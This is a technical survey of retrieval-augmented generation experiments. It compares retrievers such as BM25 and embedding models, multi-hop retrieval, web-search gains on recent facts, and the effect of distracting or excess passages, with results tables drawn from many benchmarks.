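Adding the 370,000 random articles lowered Llama's score on new single-hop questions by about 8 points with Contriever and 9 with BM25. On new multi-hop questions, Contriever's already small gain fell from 3.5 points to 0.8. The original pages were all still in the collection, so the added articles must have displaced them in the search results, as the extra profiles did in LIMIT. Even the larger collection has well under a tenth of the articles in English Wikipedia, so the gains from searching all of Wikipedia could be smaller still.

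The alternative to retrieval is training the model on the new text. Tang and colleagues continued training Llama on the 15,000 pages and on 552,000 questions and answers generated from them. Its closed-book accuracy on new single-hop facts rose from 10.8% to at most 17.3%, far below the 72.7% it reached with Contriever.

Training did relatively better on multi-hop questions. Mistral, trained only on the questions and answers, scored 27.5% on new multi-hop questions without passages, compared with 23.6% for the untrained model with Contriever. Combining training and retrieval gave 29.3%. Some of this improvement may not come from new knowledge, since the same training also raised Mistral's score with gold evidence from 56.0% to 66.2%. The model may have learned to combine facts better, or to give short answers that suit exact-match scoring.

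Llama's accuracy on new single-hop questions fell from 72.7% to 69.1% when it reviewed its own Contriever-based answers against the same kind of retrieved passages.

### Old and new facts through a web search

A collection of 15,000 relevant pages is a poor test of how well a search engine covers recent facts. *LiveSearchBench* used Google Search instead. Its 2025 questions come from differences between the May and August 2025 copies of Wikidata, and its 2021 questions from differences between the September and December 2021 copies. The models had very probably seen many of the 2021 facts in training.

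Each batch has 150 questions at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 50 at level 3. Level 1 questions are about a single fact. Level 2 questions combine conditions that together fit only one answer, as in "Which football player has played for Real Madrid, Juventus, and Al Nassr?" Level 3 questions make a condition vaguer, for example by replacing Al Nassr with "a Saudi Arabian club", and add another hop. A database query confirms that each question has exactly one answer in the later copy.

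In the plain RAG condition, the reader received at most three passages. The table compares this condition with answering from memory. Scores are exact-match percentages, averaged equally over the three levels.

| Reader | 2021, no passages | 2021, RAG | Gain (points) | 2025, no passages | 2025, RAG | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.0 | 26.7 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
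| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.7 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 2.8 | 16.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 40.3 | 24.3 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.9 | 52.8 | 31.9 | 7.0 | 26.6 | 19.6 |

Retrieval added more points on the 2021 facts than on the 2025 facts for all three Qwen models, and about the same on both for Llama. Points correspond to the number of extra questions answered. *LiveSearchBench* emphasizes that retrieval helps more with the 2025 facts, but for most of the models this is true only in relative terms. Retrieval multiplied Qwen2.5-14B's score by 3.8 on the 2025 facts and by 2.5 on the 2021 facts, but it added 20 points in 2025 and 32 in 2021. When the starting score is close to zero, even a small gain in points produces a large ratio.

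If the batches differed only in how much the models had memorized, retrieval should have added more points in 2025, since the models had more to gain from the passages. The gain was smaller, which suggests that the three passages contained the answer less often. Web pages about a change made in 2021 have had years to accumulate, but those about a change made in mid-2025 have had only months. A model may also find it easier to pick the right answer out of a passage when it has partly memorized the fact. *LiveSearchBench* does not measure how often the passages were sufficient, and notes that the two batches may differ in difficulty by chance.

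The gain also fell as difficulty rose. For Qwen2.5-14B on the 2025 facts, it was 27 points at level 1, 22 at level 2 and 10 at level 3. The small drop from level 1 to level 2 makes sense because the level 2 questions name all their conditions, so no bridge entity is missing from the query. One biography of the footballer could cover all three clubs. The drop to level 3 is uncertain because it rests on only 50 questions, which gives Qwen2.5-14B's RAG score of 18% a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way.

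### Rare names and helpful details

Some systems did worse on questions about single facts from 2025 (level 1) than on questions that combine facts (level 2). Search-R1, a method that trains a model to search several times, scored 29.3% at level 1 and 38.0% at level 2 with a Qwen2.5-14B base model. *LiveSearchBench* attributes such reversals to a rare-entity effect. Level 1 questions often concern obscure or recently added people and things that few web pages cover. Level 2 questions give extra details, which help the search engine find the right page.

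Plain RAG did not show the reversal with any of the four readers. Qwen2.5-14B with plain RAG, for example, scored 34.7% at level 1 and 27.0% at level 2. A system that can search several times may make better use of the extra details because it can try them in different combinations. This explanation is untested, since *LiveSearchBench* does not report accuracy by how rare the entities are. The 9-point difference for Search-R1 is only about 1.4 standard errors, although several other systems that search repeatedly showed the same pattern.

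Two other studies fit the explanation. *FactNet* (2026) examined the errors that a RAG system still made when it searched evidence sentences from a November 2025 snapshot. It attributed 27% of them to questions about rare entities for which the snapshot had no evidence, 42% to multi-hop reasoning, and 31% to the snapshot being out of date. Even a perfect retriever could not have found evidence for the first group.

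HybridRAG-Bench, by Lin and colleagues, provides evidence that added details help. They collected recent scientific preprints in three fields and extracted a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations. A language model then wrote 2,869 questions from paths through the graph and the matching text. In a sample of 300, human reviewers judged 96% of the questions answerable and 92% of the reference answers correct. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, as graded by a language model, first without passages, then with RAG.

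| Question type | AI research (%) | Policy (%) | Bioinformatics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 21 → 54 | 18 → 52 | 20 → 52 |
| Single-hop with a condition | 20 → 68 | 16 → 68 | 19 → 69 |
| Multi-hop | 16 → 42 | 15 → 35 | 7 → 35 |
| Difficult multi-hop | 18 → 29 | 15 → 23 | 17 → 22 |
| Counterfactual | 68 → 49 | 69 → 23 | 56 → 41 |
| Open-ended | 46 → 85 | 34 → 72 | 41 → 79 |

Retrieval added 32–34 points on plain single-hop questions and 47–52 on those with a condition such as a date. The condition makes the question more specific, which probably helps the embedding retriever, though these questions may also differ in other ways. Retrieval added 20–27 points on regular multi-hop questions but only 5–12 on difficult ones. The difficult ones pass through entities with many connections, so more passages look relevant.

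RAG's measured gain again depends on the baseline. Qwen2.5-72B scored 21–24% on the difficult multi-hop questions when it reasoned step by step without passages. Compared with that, RAG scored 5.6 points higher in AI research and 2.5 points higher in policy, but 0.5 points lower in bioinformatics.

Answering a counterfactual question means predicting how a result would change if a method or condition were different. The model answered most of these questions correctly without retrieved passages, and retrieval lowered its accuracy in all three fields. Because they mainly test reasoning, they raise the overall closed-book score on a benchmark of supposedly unseen facts. The single-hop and multi-hop rows are therefore more useful than the average for measuring what retrieval adds to factual knowledge.

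The documents contained the information needed to answer the difficult multi-hop questions. EvoReasoner, a system that reads text and also follows relations in the knowledge graph, answered 49–56% of them with the same language model. This result probably overstates its advantage on ordinary questions, because Lin and colleagues generated the test questions from paths through that graph.

### Questions that the collection cannot answer

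A search for recent facts can also fail because the collection lacks them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test for this case in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*. They took topics from two existing document collections and found recent articles on those topics from news sites, preprint servers and a medical database. The open model Llama 3.3 70B then wrote questions that each combine two to six chunks of text, including at least one from the new articles.

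The RAG systems could search only the original collections, and each question needed at least one fact missing from them. A good system should then abstain or ask for clarification. Systems using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gave acceptable replies to only 23–28% of the 3,048 questions, and the share fell as the number of hops rose. They answered 12–19% of the questions correctly, apparently from memory or by guessing, although the questions came from recent articles.

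Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could get the answers without connecting the facts. They gave models the needed evidence, then repeated the test in a form that prevented the models from combining it properly. Models kept up to 96.7% of their score on MultiHop-RAG, an earlier news-based benchmark, but at most 23.6% on the new questions. A high score on a set of multi-hop questions is therefore weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning unless its makers have tested for such shortcuts.

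Even when given all the evidence, the best model's answers to the new questions had a token F1 of only 31.9%, compared with 84.4% on MultiHop-RAG. F1 penalizes different wording, but some of the low scores may also reflect faulty questions or reference answers, since Llama 3.3 70B both wrote and checked the questions and people reviewed only a subset. The test also can't measure how much retrieval raises accuracy, because the collection never contains all the evidence.

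### Larger models and recent news

The reader models in the Wikidata tests had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and a stronger model might make better use of the same search results. Two studies from 2026 used much stronger models, but they also let the models search several times and choose their own queries, so their results are not directly comparable with those from one-pass retrieval.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write questions from groups of news articles about the same event, requiring each question to use more than one article. A researcher checked the 200 questions in the main test set, all about events from November and December 2025. Models could make up to five searches and open up to five pages.

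Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) selected 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing sets, including FreshQA, for *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models in each study.

| Questions | Model | Without search | With search | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, late 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0 | 84.5 | 74.5 |
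| News, late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 82.0 | 69.0 |
| News, late 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 74.0 | 52.5 |
| News, late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 60.5 | 40.0 |
| Fast-changing facts | GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 | 21.5 |
| Fast-changing facts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 | 30.6 |
| Fast-changing facts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 | 22.9 |
| Fast-changing facts | Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7 | 40.3 | 23.6 |

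Search added 40–75 points for these models on the news questions, even though each question draws on several articles. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.5 points on new multi-hop questions from Wikidata. Stronger models and repeated searches explain some of the difference, but the questions differ too. Articles about the same event share names and words with the question, so a search can find them all without first identifying a bridge entity. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only one search, GPT-5.2 still scored 62.5%, 41 points above its score without search.

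Search helped some models less. The open model GPT-OSS-120B improved only from 10% to 27%. Kimi K2 Thinking improved from 14% to 48%, but it misformatted its search or browsing commands on 44% of the questions, so its lower score partly reflects trouble operating the tool. GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's own search service reached 90%, so at least nine in ten questions were answerable from the web.

The gains on the fast-changing facts were smaller, partly because the models already knew or could guess more of the answers. GPT-5.4 answered nearly half of the questions correctly without search, so search could add at most 51 points. Many of the questions were also especially hard. One of the three sets, SealQA, consists of questions revised until leading models consistently failed, and GPT-5.4 with search answered only 54.7% of them correctly. With 144 questions in all, the margin of error on an overall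 score is about ±8 points, so the differences between some of these models could be due to chance.

Reference answers to questions about changing facts also go out of date. When Hu and colleagues checked the failures of the two best systems by hand, they found that some reference answers were wrong. In 76% of these annotation errors, the correct answer had changed since the question was written, and in another 10% the source page no longer supported the answer. Unless researchers recheck the answers shortly before a test, a system can lose points for giving the current answer.

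## Experiments that change the retriever

To measure the retriever's effect on accuracy, an experiment can keep the questions, documents and reader the same and change only the retriever. If accuracy changes by more than chance would explain, the retriever is the cause. Tests with live web search cannot isolate this effect, because search companies do not disclose how they rank pages and the web keeps changing. A related experiment skips the search and gives the reader the gold evidence, which shows how many questions it could answer if retrieval were perfect.

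In these experiments, switching retrievers often changes accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points. The best retriever depends on the documents, the settings and how the reader model writes its queries.

### A fixed collection for hard questions

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI designed to be hard to answer by browsing the web. One question asks for a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three co-authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. Each clue alone fits many documents, so finding the answer usually takes many searches.

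The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it look for web pages that supported each clue in the question. Fourteen university students then spent over 400 hours checking whether the pages supported every clue and were enough to answer the question. If the pages fell short, the students searched for more. After this check, 830 questions passed.

To add distractors, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and collected the pages Google returned for them. The finished collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 gold evidence documents, of which an average of 2.9 contain the answer.

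Each search returns five documents, cut to their first 512 tokens to save money. For 86.5% of the questions, at least one of the shortened documents contains the answer.

### Replacing BM25 with an embedding retriever

Chen and colleagues ran each reader with BM25 and then with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open embedding retriever with 8 billion parameters. The readers wrote their own queries and decided when to stop searching. In the table, recall is measured over everything a reader's searches returned for a question, and the number of searches is the average per question. In cells with two numbers, the BM25 result comes first.

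| Reader | Accuracy without search (%) | Accuracy with search (%) | Recall (%) | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 → 70.1 | 61.7 → 79.0 | 23.2 → 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 → 63.5 | 56.6 → 73.2 | 25.9 → 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open) | 3.1 | 28.7 → 42.9 | 35.5 → 52.6 | 19.5 → 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 → 36.1 | 23.0 → 50.8 | 11.2 → 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 → 35.4 | 16.4 → 36.9 | 10.4 → 8.7 |
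| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 → 28.7 | 22.8 → 35.3 | 7.4 → 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 1.0 | 3.5 → 10.4 | 3.1 → 7.8 | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Search-R1-32B (open) | 0.5 | 3.9 → 10.4 | 2.6 → 10.2 | 1.8 → 1.7 |

Accuracy rose for every reader. GPT-4.1's accuracy more than doubled, rising by 21 points, almost exactly as much as recall did. GPT-5 gained 14 points, although it was already far ahead of most other readers.

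Qwen3-32B and Search-R1-32B gained only about 7 points, probably because they ran few searches. When Chen and colleagues used the full question as a single query, Qwen3-Embedding-8B returned 14.5% of the gold evidence in its top five results, and BM25 returned 1.2%. A reader that stops after one or two searches therefore gets little of the evidence, whichever retriever it uses.

A better retriever can make up for fewer searches. The smaller open model gpt-oss-20B scored 29.9% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and about 14 searches per question. With BM25, it scored 21.1%, even though it used a setting that makes it reason longer and made 27 searches per question.

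BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which feature matters. Comparing Qwen3 retrievers of different sizes is a narrower test. Search-R1-32B scored 5.7% with the 0.6-billion-parameter version, 9.4% with the 4-billion version and 10.4% with the 8-billion version.

GPT-5 and o3 answered many questions without any search. Chen and colleagues suspect they were trained on BrowseComp. If so, the table understates how much the retriever matters for these two models.

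### Later results on the same questions

Tevatron, a project that makes retrieval software, publishes the benchmark's leaderboard data, with entries up to February 2026. GPT-5-mini has the highest score, 80.0%, using the openJiuwen search system. GPT-5 reached 78.4% with a search service from Mixedbread. Every reader that the benchmark's makers tested with both Qwen3-Embedding-8B and BM25 scored higher with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. GLM-4.7, an open model and one of the newest they tested, scored 50.2% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 33.3% with BM25.

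Factors other than the retriever can also have a large effect on leaderboard scores. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120B scored 29.2% with BM25 and 44.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. These scores differ slightly from those in the table because the leaderboard uses a different judge. In December, the same model scored 43.6% and 57.0% with the same two retrievers, and it searched more than twice as often. The improvement between the two dates is about as large as the effect of changing the retriever.

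One possible reason is a change in the software that runs the model. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Chen and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss-20B with a newer version of that software, and accuracy rose from 34.6% to 42.1%. Comparisons between retrievers are therefore reliable only when the runs use the same software and settings.

### Supplying the gold evidence

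When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the gold evidence for each question, it answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 35.4% when it searched with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Annotators confirmed that the documents contained what was needed for the questions it still got wrong with the gold evidence, so those errors came from the reader model.

Document ranking explains only part of the 58-point gap. GPT-4.1 wrote the queries and stopped on its own after about nine searches, and a different reader might have found more with the same retriever. The gold evidence also comes without the distractors that a search returns. Some of the loss came from showing only the start of each document. When GPT-4.1 could also open full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

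Better ranking had a large effect on its own. Chen and colleagues added a reranker, a second model that compares the retriever's top results with the query and reorders them. When Qwen3-8B reordered the top 20 results, GPT-4.1's recall rose from 36.9% to 51.5% and its accuracy from 35.4% to 47.1%, with almost the same number of searches.

The 93.5% figure is also partly due to how the questions were chosen, because the annotators removed those that the documents could not answer. Not every reader would do as well, since Llama-3.1-8B answered only about half of Tang and colleagues' new multi-hop questions when given gold evidence. Accuracy with gold evidence is also not a strict upper limit, because a search may find useful documents that the annotators did not label.

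### A larger collection

A collection of 100,000 documents is much smaller than the web, so Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million educational web pages to test whether size matters. With the full question as the query, Qwen3-Embedding-8B's recall in the top five fell from 14.5% to 11.6%, because some of the new pages displaced the original documents, as the extra profiles did in LIMIT.

BM25's recall rose from 1.2% to 2.2% with the larger collection, which Chen and colleagues think gave it better estimates of how rare each word is. The retrievers still ranked in the same order. A later version of the benchmark, described in *CORE* (2026), moves the questions to a general web collection of 553 million documents and keeps only the questions whose hops are all supported there.

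### BM25 with better settings

The low BM25 scores in *BrowseComp-Plus* depend heavily on how the researchers set up the retriever. Meng and colleagues tested five retrievers on the same questions with two open models. In one condition, the retriever searched whole documents and the model received the first 512 tokens of each result, as before. In the other, the retriever searched the same collection split into 2.8 million passages of at most 250 words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

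| Retriever | Kind | gpt-oss-20B, documents | gpt-oss-20B, passages | GLM-4.7-Flash, documents | GLM-4.7-Flash, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | shared words | 25.9 | 57.2 | 19.6 | 44.5 |
| SPLADE-v3 | learned word weights | 47.6 | 51.6 | 44.8 | 46.6 |
| ColBERTv2 | multi-vector | 48.1 | 52.1 | 43.0 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | single vector | 42.1 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 35.7 |
| RepLLaMA | single vector | 36.3 | 40.6 | 33.0 | 33.1 |

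With gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 16 points higher than BM25 on documents but 16 points lower on passages. SPLADE-v3 and ColBERTv2 beat both single-vector retrievers in every column, despite being far smaller.

The BM25 formula explains much of the reversal. Chen and colleagues used k_1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4. With these settings, the fraction in the formula is 0.53 for a document of average length that contains a query word once, and 0.71 for a document ten times as long that contains the word ten times. The word is equally frequent in both relative to length, so the longer document ranks higher simply because it is long. With b = 1, the two fractions are equal for any value of k_1. Passages are all of similar length, so b matters much less for them.

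BM25 was also at a disadvantage because it matched words anywhere in a document, while the reader received only the beginning. When Meng and colleagues indexed only the first 512 tokens of each document, gpt-oss-20B's accuracy with BM25 rose from 25.9% to 51.3%. With settings that had worked well on another collection of long documents (k_1 = 3.8 and b = 0.87), accuracy was 44.3%, about level with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The best settings they found gave 50.6%, but they had picked these using the test questions, which favors BM25.

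GPT-5's 14-point gain is therefore good evidence that the retriever matters, but not that embedding retrievers are better than BM25. Meng and colleagues did not test GPT-5 with the improved BM25, which might shrink or reverse the advantage of Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

Recall can also be misleading when the unit of retrieval changes. With SPLADE-v3, moving from documents to passages lowered gpt-oss-20B's recall from 62.8% to 54.5% but raised its accuracy from 47.6% to 51.6%. A document counts as found even if the needed fact lies beyond the part the model receives. Passages also appear to leave room for more searches. The model finished 98% of the questions with passages but 82% with documents, and questions on which it ran out of room counted as wrong.

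Adding the reranker monoT5-3B to BM25 on passages brought gpt-oss-20B to 68.9%. gpt-oss-20B is a small model that anyone can download, and the reranker is even smaller, but this score is close to the 70.1% that GPT-5 reached with Qwen3-Embedding-8B on documents.

### The queries that models write

Many retrievers based on language models learned from questions in ordinary language. The readers in these tests often write something quite different. For a question about a football match, gpt-oss-20B searched for

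> "90+7" attendance 61700

Such a query suits BM25 but contains little meaning for an embedding retriever to represent.

Meng and colleagues tested this explanation by having a model rewrite each query as a question before the search. Rewriting the query alone did not help. The query

> "61,880" football attendance

became a question about what the number 61,880 is. When the rewriting model also received the reader's latest reasoning, it asked instead which football match had an attendance of 61,880. With these fuller questions, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.9% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and from 51.6% to 55.7% for SPLADE-v3. For BM25 it slipped from 57.2% to 55.7%.

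Meng and colleagues conclude that the mismatch severely limits these retrievers, but their results suggest it plays a smaller role, at least for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Rewriting closed only about 4 points of the 16-point gap between that retriever and BM25. Some of the remaining gap may come from the passages, since the retriever was trained on much longer texts.

Newer retrievers use the reader's reasoning when they search. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes AgentIR-4B, which encodes the reasoning and the query together as a single vector. *ITER* (2026) trains a retriever on records of earlier searches by AI agents and adds the main question and previous queries to each new query.

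### Searching for scientific papers

BM25 also did best in *SAGE*, where Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested searches for scientific papers. Their benchmark has 1,200 questions and about 200,000 papers from four fields. Half the questions are short-answer and describe one paper by its publication details, its figures and the references it shares with another paper. The other half are open-ended requests for background reading, each with several correct papers. The reader was DR Tulu, an open model trained to do research with a search tool.

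For the short-answer questions, the scores below are the percentage of target papers found. For the open-ended questions, they are recall, with the most relevant papers given double weight. gte-Qwen2-7B and ReasonIR are both embedding retrievers built on language models, and ReasonIR was trained specifically for searches that take reasoning.

| Questions | Results per search | BM25 | gte-Qwen2-7B | ReasonIR |
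|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer | 5 | 75.8 | 46.9 | 38.7 |
| Short-answer | 10 | 81.2 | 63.0 | 49.3 |
| Open-ended | 5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 17.3 |
| Open-ended | 10 | 30.7 | 33.0 | 26.2 |

On the short-answer questions, BM25 scored 29 points higher than gte-Qwen2-7B with five results per search and 18 points higher with ten. On the open-ended questions, the two scored nearly the same.

Hu and colleagues attribute BM25's lead largely to DR Tulu's queries, which are strings of keywords. Query style can't be the whole explanation, though, because BM25 also won clearly when they tested Search-R1-32B, which writes its queries in ordinary language. In that test, BM25 found 35.0% of the target papers, against 17.5% for gte-Qwen2-7B and 12.9% for ReasonIR.

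BM25 probably also benefits from the way the questions were made. Many clues name papers that the target paper cites, and BM25 can match those titles word for word in the target's reference list. In line with this, removing the clues about related papers cut DR Tulu's accuracy with BM25 by about a quarter, more than removing any other kind of clue. A researcher who remembers only the gist of a paper would give BM25 much less to match.

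Hu and colleagues also discuss why their ranking differs from the one in *BrowseComp-Plus*. The papers they search are twice as long as the web documents, and the evidence is spread through them rather than concentrated near the top. They also note that Qwen3-Embedding-8B covered only the first 4,096 tokens of each document, so irrelevant text further down did not affect it, while BM25 indexed everything. This fits with what Meng and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues also suggest that the readers in *BrowseComp-Plus* write queries in ordinary language, but this fits less well with the strings of numbers and quoted phrases that Meng and colleagues recorded on the same questions.

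Other tests give mixed results. *T-Search* (2026) ran the same search agent with different retrievers. BM25 did best on two of the test sets but worse on BrowseComp-Plus, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B with a reranker had the highest average.

### When the reader reacts to the retriever

When a model searches repeatedly, it bases each query on the results of the last one, so changing the retriever also changes the queries. In an example from Hu and colleagues, DR Tulu was looking for a paper that uses physics-informed heuristics. ReasonIR returned papers with "physics-informed" in the title, the model emphasized that phrase in its next queries, and the results drifted further from the target. With BM25, similar queries did not drift from the target. The measured difference between the two retrievers therefore includes the effect of different queries.

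The reader can also compensate for a weak retriever by searching repeatedly. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Qwen3-Embedding-8B returned twelve times as much gold evidence as BM25 when the full question was used as a single query, but only 1.3 times as much after GPT-5 had made more than 20 searches with each. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) also found that letting an agent run the search roughly halved the gap between weaker and stronger embedding models.

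For someone choosing a retriever for a particular model, the combined effect is the right thing to measure, but it does not show how well the retrievers would handle identical queries. Researchers could test this by recording one reader's queries and running them all through each retriever, though the reader could not then adjust its queries based on the results.

### How retrieval declines with each hop

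Final accuracy also doesn't show at which hop the search fails. In *GRITHopper*, Erker, Reimers and Gurevych (2025) measured retrieval at each hop, with no reader answering the questions. Their retriever, also called GRITHopper, encodes the question and the passages found so far as a single vector for the next search. For the question about *The North Star*, the second search would include the passage that names Frederick Douglass.

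A hop succeeds only if the right passage is among the top k results and every earlier hop succeeded. The score for hop four is therefore the share of four-hop questions for which the retriever found all four passages. The table gives results on MuSiQue in percent, first for k = 1 and then for k = 10.

| Retriever | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRITHopper | 94.3 / 99.8 | 76.1 / 98.6 | 55.5 / 91.1 | 32.1 / 69.6 |
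| GRITLM | 91.2 / 100.0 | 57.5 / 96.6 | 22.3 / 83.3 | 5.4 / 51.9 |
| Beam Retriever | 88.8 / 97.0 | 60.7 / 90.4 | 30.7 / 77.3 | 12.8 / 51.6 |
| GRITLM with sub-questions from GPT-4o | 82.0 / 97.4 | 48.5 / 85.4 | 13.4 / 42.2 | 2.0 / 14.8 |

GRITHopper is GRITLM with extra training on multi-hop searches. At k = 1, that training makes a difference of 3 points at the first hop and 27 at the fourth. A test on single-hop questions would have shown hardly any difference between the two models.

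The decline is steeper than a constant per-hop failure rate would produce. At k = 10, GRITHopper nearly always finds the first passage, but it finds all four for only 69.6% of four-hop questions. That is an average success rate of 91% per hop, so it must do considerably worse on the later hops than on the first. A larger k helps a lot, but these scores are optimistic for real systems, which have to pick the right passage from the ten before they can search for the next.

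In the last row, GPT-4o wrote a simpler question for each hop and GRITLM searched for it. Erker and colleagues found that these sub-questions often left out needed context. The system had only one attempt at each hop, so the result provides little evidence about models that can revise a failed query.

Results were better on HoVer, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. GRITHopper scored above 91% at k = 1 at every hop, although very few of the claims have four hops. On MultiHop-RAG, which GRITHopper was not trained on, its score fell from 77.0% at the first hop to 18.6% at the fourth.

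### Finding the right database

In a company, the facts for one question may be in several databases, so the system must also choose where to search. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this by simulating a retail business with five tables and three text collections and writing 1,680 questions about it. One question is about the average review rating of the seller who broadcast a certain brand of canned vegetables. The seller's name, the bridge entity, appears in the sales scripts, but the ratings are stored elsewhere.

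In a comparison of seven systems that all used gpt-oss-120B as the reader and the same embedding model, graded accuracy ranged from 8.5% to 42.9%. A single embedding search scored 11.5% and a single database query 18.2%. The best system, RetailRAG, plans a series of lookups and passes the result of each one to the next. The systems also differ in how they plan and recover from errors, so the spread is not purely an effect of retrieval.

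A comparison by Choi and colleagues better isolates the effect of the search. They gave the single-query system a summary of what each table contains and how the tables connect, and its accuracy rose from 18.2% to 29.6%. The reader and the number of calls to it stayed the same.

Choi and colleagues also ran RetailRAG with ten different readers and scored each one's choice of sources using F1, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary sources. GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 0.76 on the simplest questions to 0.61 on the hardest multi-source questions, while its accuracy fell much further, from 74% to 41%. They take this as a sign that models often fail to combine evidence from the right sources. Some of those failures may still be retrieval errors, since a model can choose the right table or text collection and then pull the wrong record from it.

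## Experiments with more, distracting and outdated passages

A RAG system gives the reader model only the k passages that the retriever ranks highest. Each extra passage may supply a missing fact, but it may also mislead a reader that would otherwise have answered correctly.

### The choice of k

The break-even reasoning for retrieval as a whole also applies to each extra passage. Suppose a passage that supplies a missing fact raises expected accuracy by 50 points, and any other passage lowers it by 0.5 points. The next passage is worth adding if it has more than about a 1% chance of helping. If the harm is 5 points, the threshold rises to 9%. A good retriever ranks useful passages near the top, so the chance that the next one helps falls as k grows. Accuracy should therefore rise at first and then level off or decline, as it did in the tests by Tang and colleagues.

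Multi-hop questions need a larger k, because a passage may add little until the reader has the others in the chain. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports a test with two needed facts hidden in a million characters of text. The search had to return the top 920 lines, more than a fifth of the text, to cover all the evidence.

In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) varied the number of retrieved passages on Natural Questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro and three smaller open models as readers. With the embedding retriever e5, every reader's accuracy rose and then either fell sharply or levelled off as passages were added. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or slipped only slightly. Yet e5 was the better retriever, with a relevant passage in its top 40 for 90% of the questions, against 73% for BM25.

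One explanation for this result is that e5 finds most of the right passages early, so later ones add little, while BM25 keeps finding new ones. Another is that e5's wrong passages may do more harm. To test the second explanation, Jin and colleagues gave three readers one passage with the answer and a growing number of wrong passages, chosen by e5, by BM25, by a third retriever or at random. Since the right passage was always there, only the wrong ones could change accuracy. Accuracy generally fell as their number grew, and e5's wrong passages lowered it more than BM25's or random ones did. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well but not retrieved ones.

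The wrong passages a strong retriever returns are hard to spot because they resemble the right one. A reader can easily dismiss a passage about another subject, but not one about the right person and the wrong year. Tests that hide a fact among random text therefore understate the risk of long inputs in RAG.

Models tend to make less use of the middle of a long input, so Jin and colleagues put the highest-ranked passages at the two ends, in the order 1, 3, 5, ..., 6, 4, 2. This reordering made almost no difference with few passages but consistently raised accuracy with many.

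More text can also help when it comes from the right document. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked multiple-choice questions about news articles. GPT-4o-mini usually scored above 93% when given the full article, higher than when given the three best-matching segments from the whole collection. In practice, the right article isn't known in advance, but a system can search for short passages and then open the page that contains the best match.

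### How much one distractor costs

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how distracting individual passages are. They gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

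The researchers then placed such passages beside the gold passage for questions from Natural Questions. Adding one passage with an effect above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points in seven open models. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81.1% to 75.2%, and Qwen-2.5-3B from 80.9% to 69.4%. Passages with an effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points. The average wrong passage probably does less harm than those with an effect above 0.8, because the researchers picked those for being distracting.

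A passage can lead a model to give a wrong answer even when the passage denies that answer. For example, one question was which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the gold passage pointed to *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor said it was a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer.

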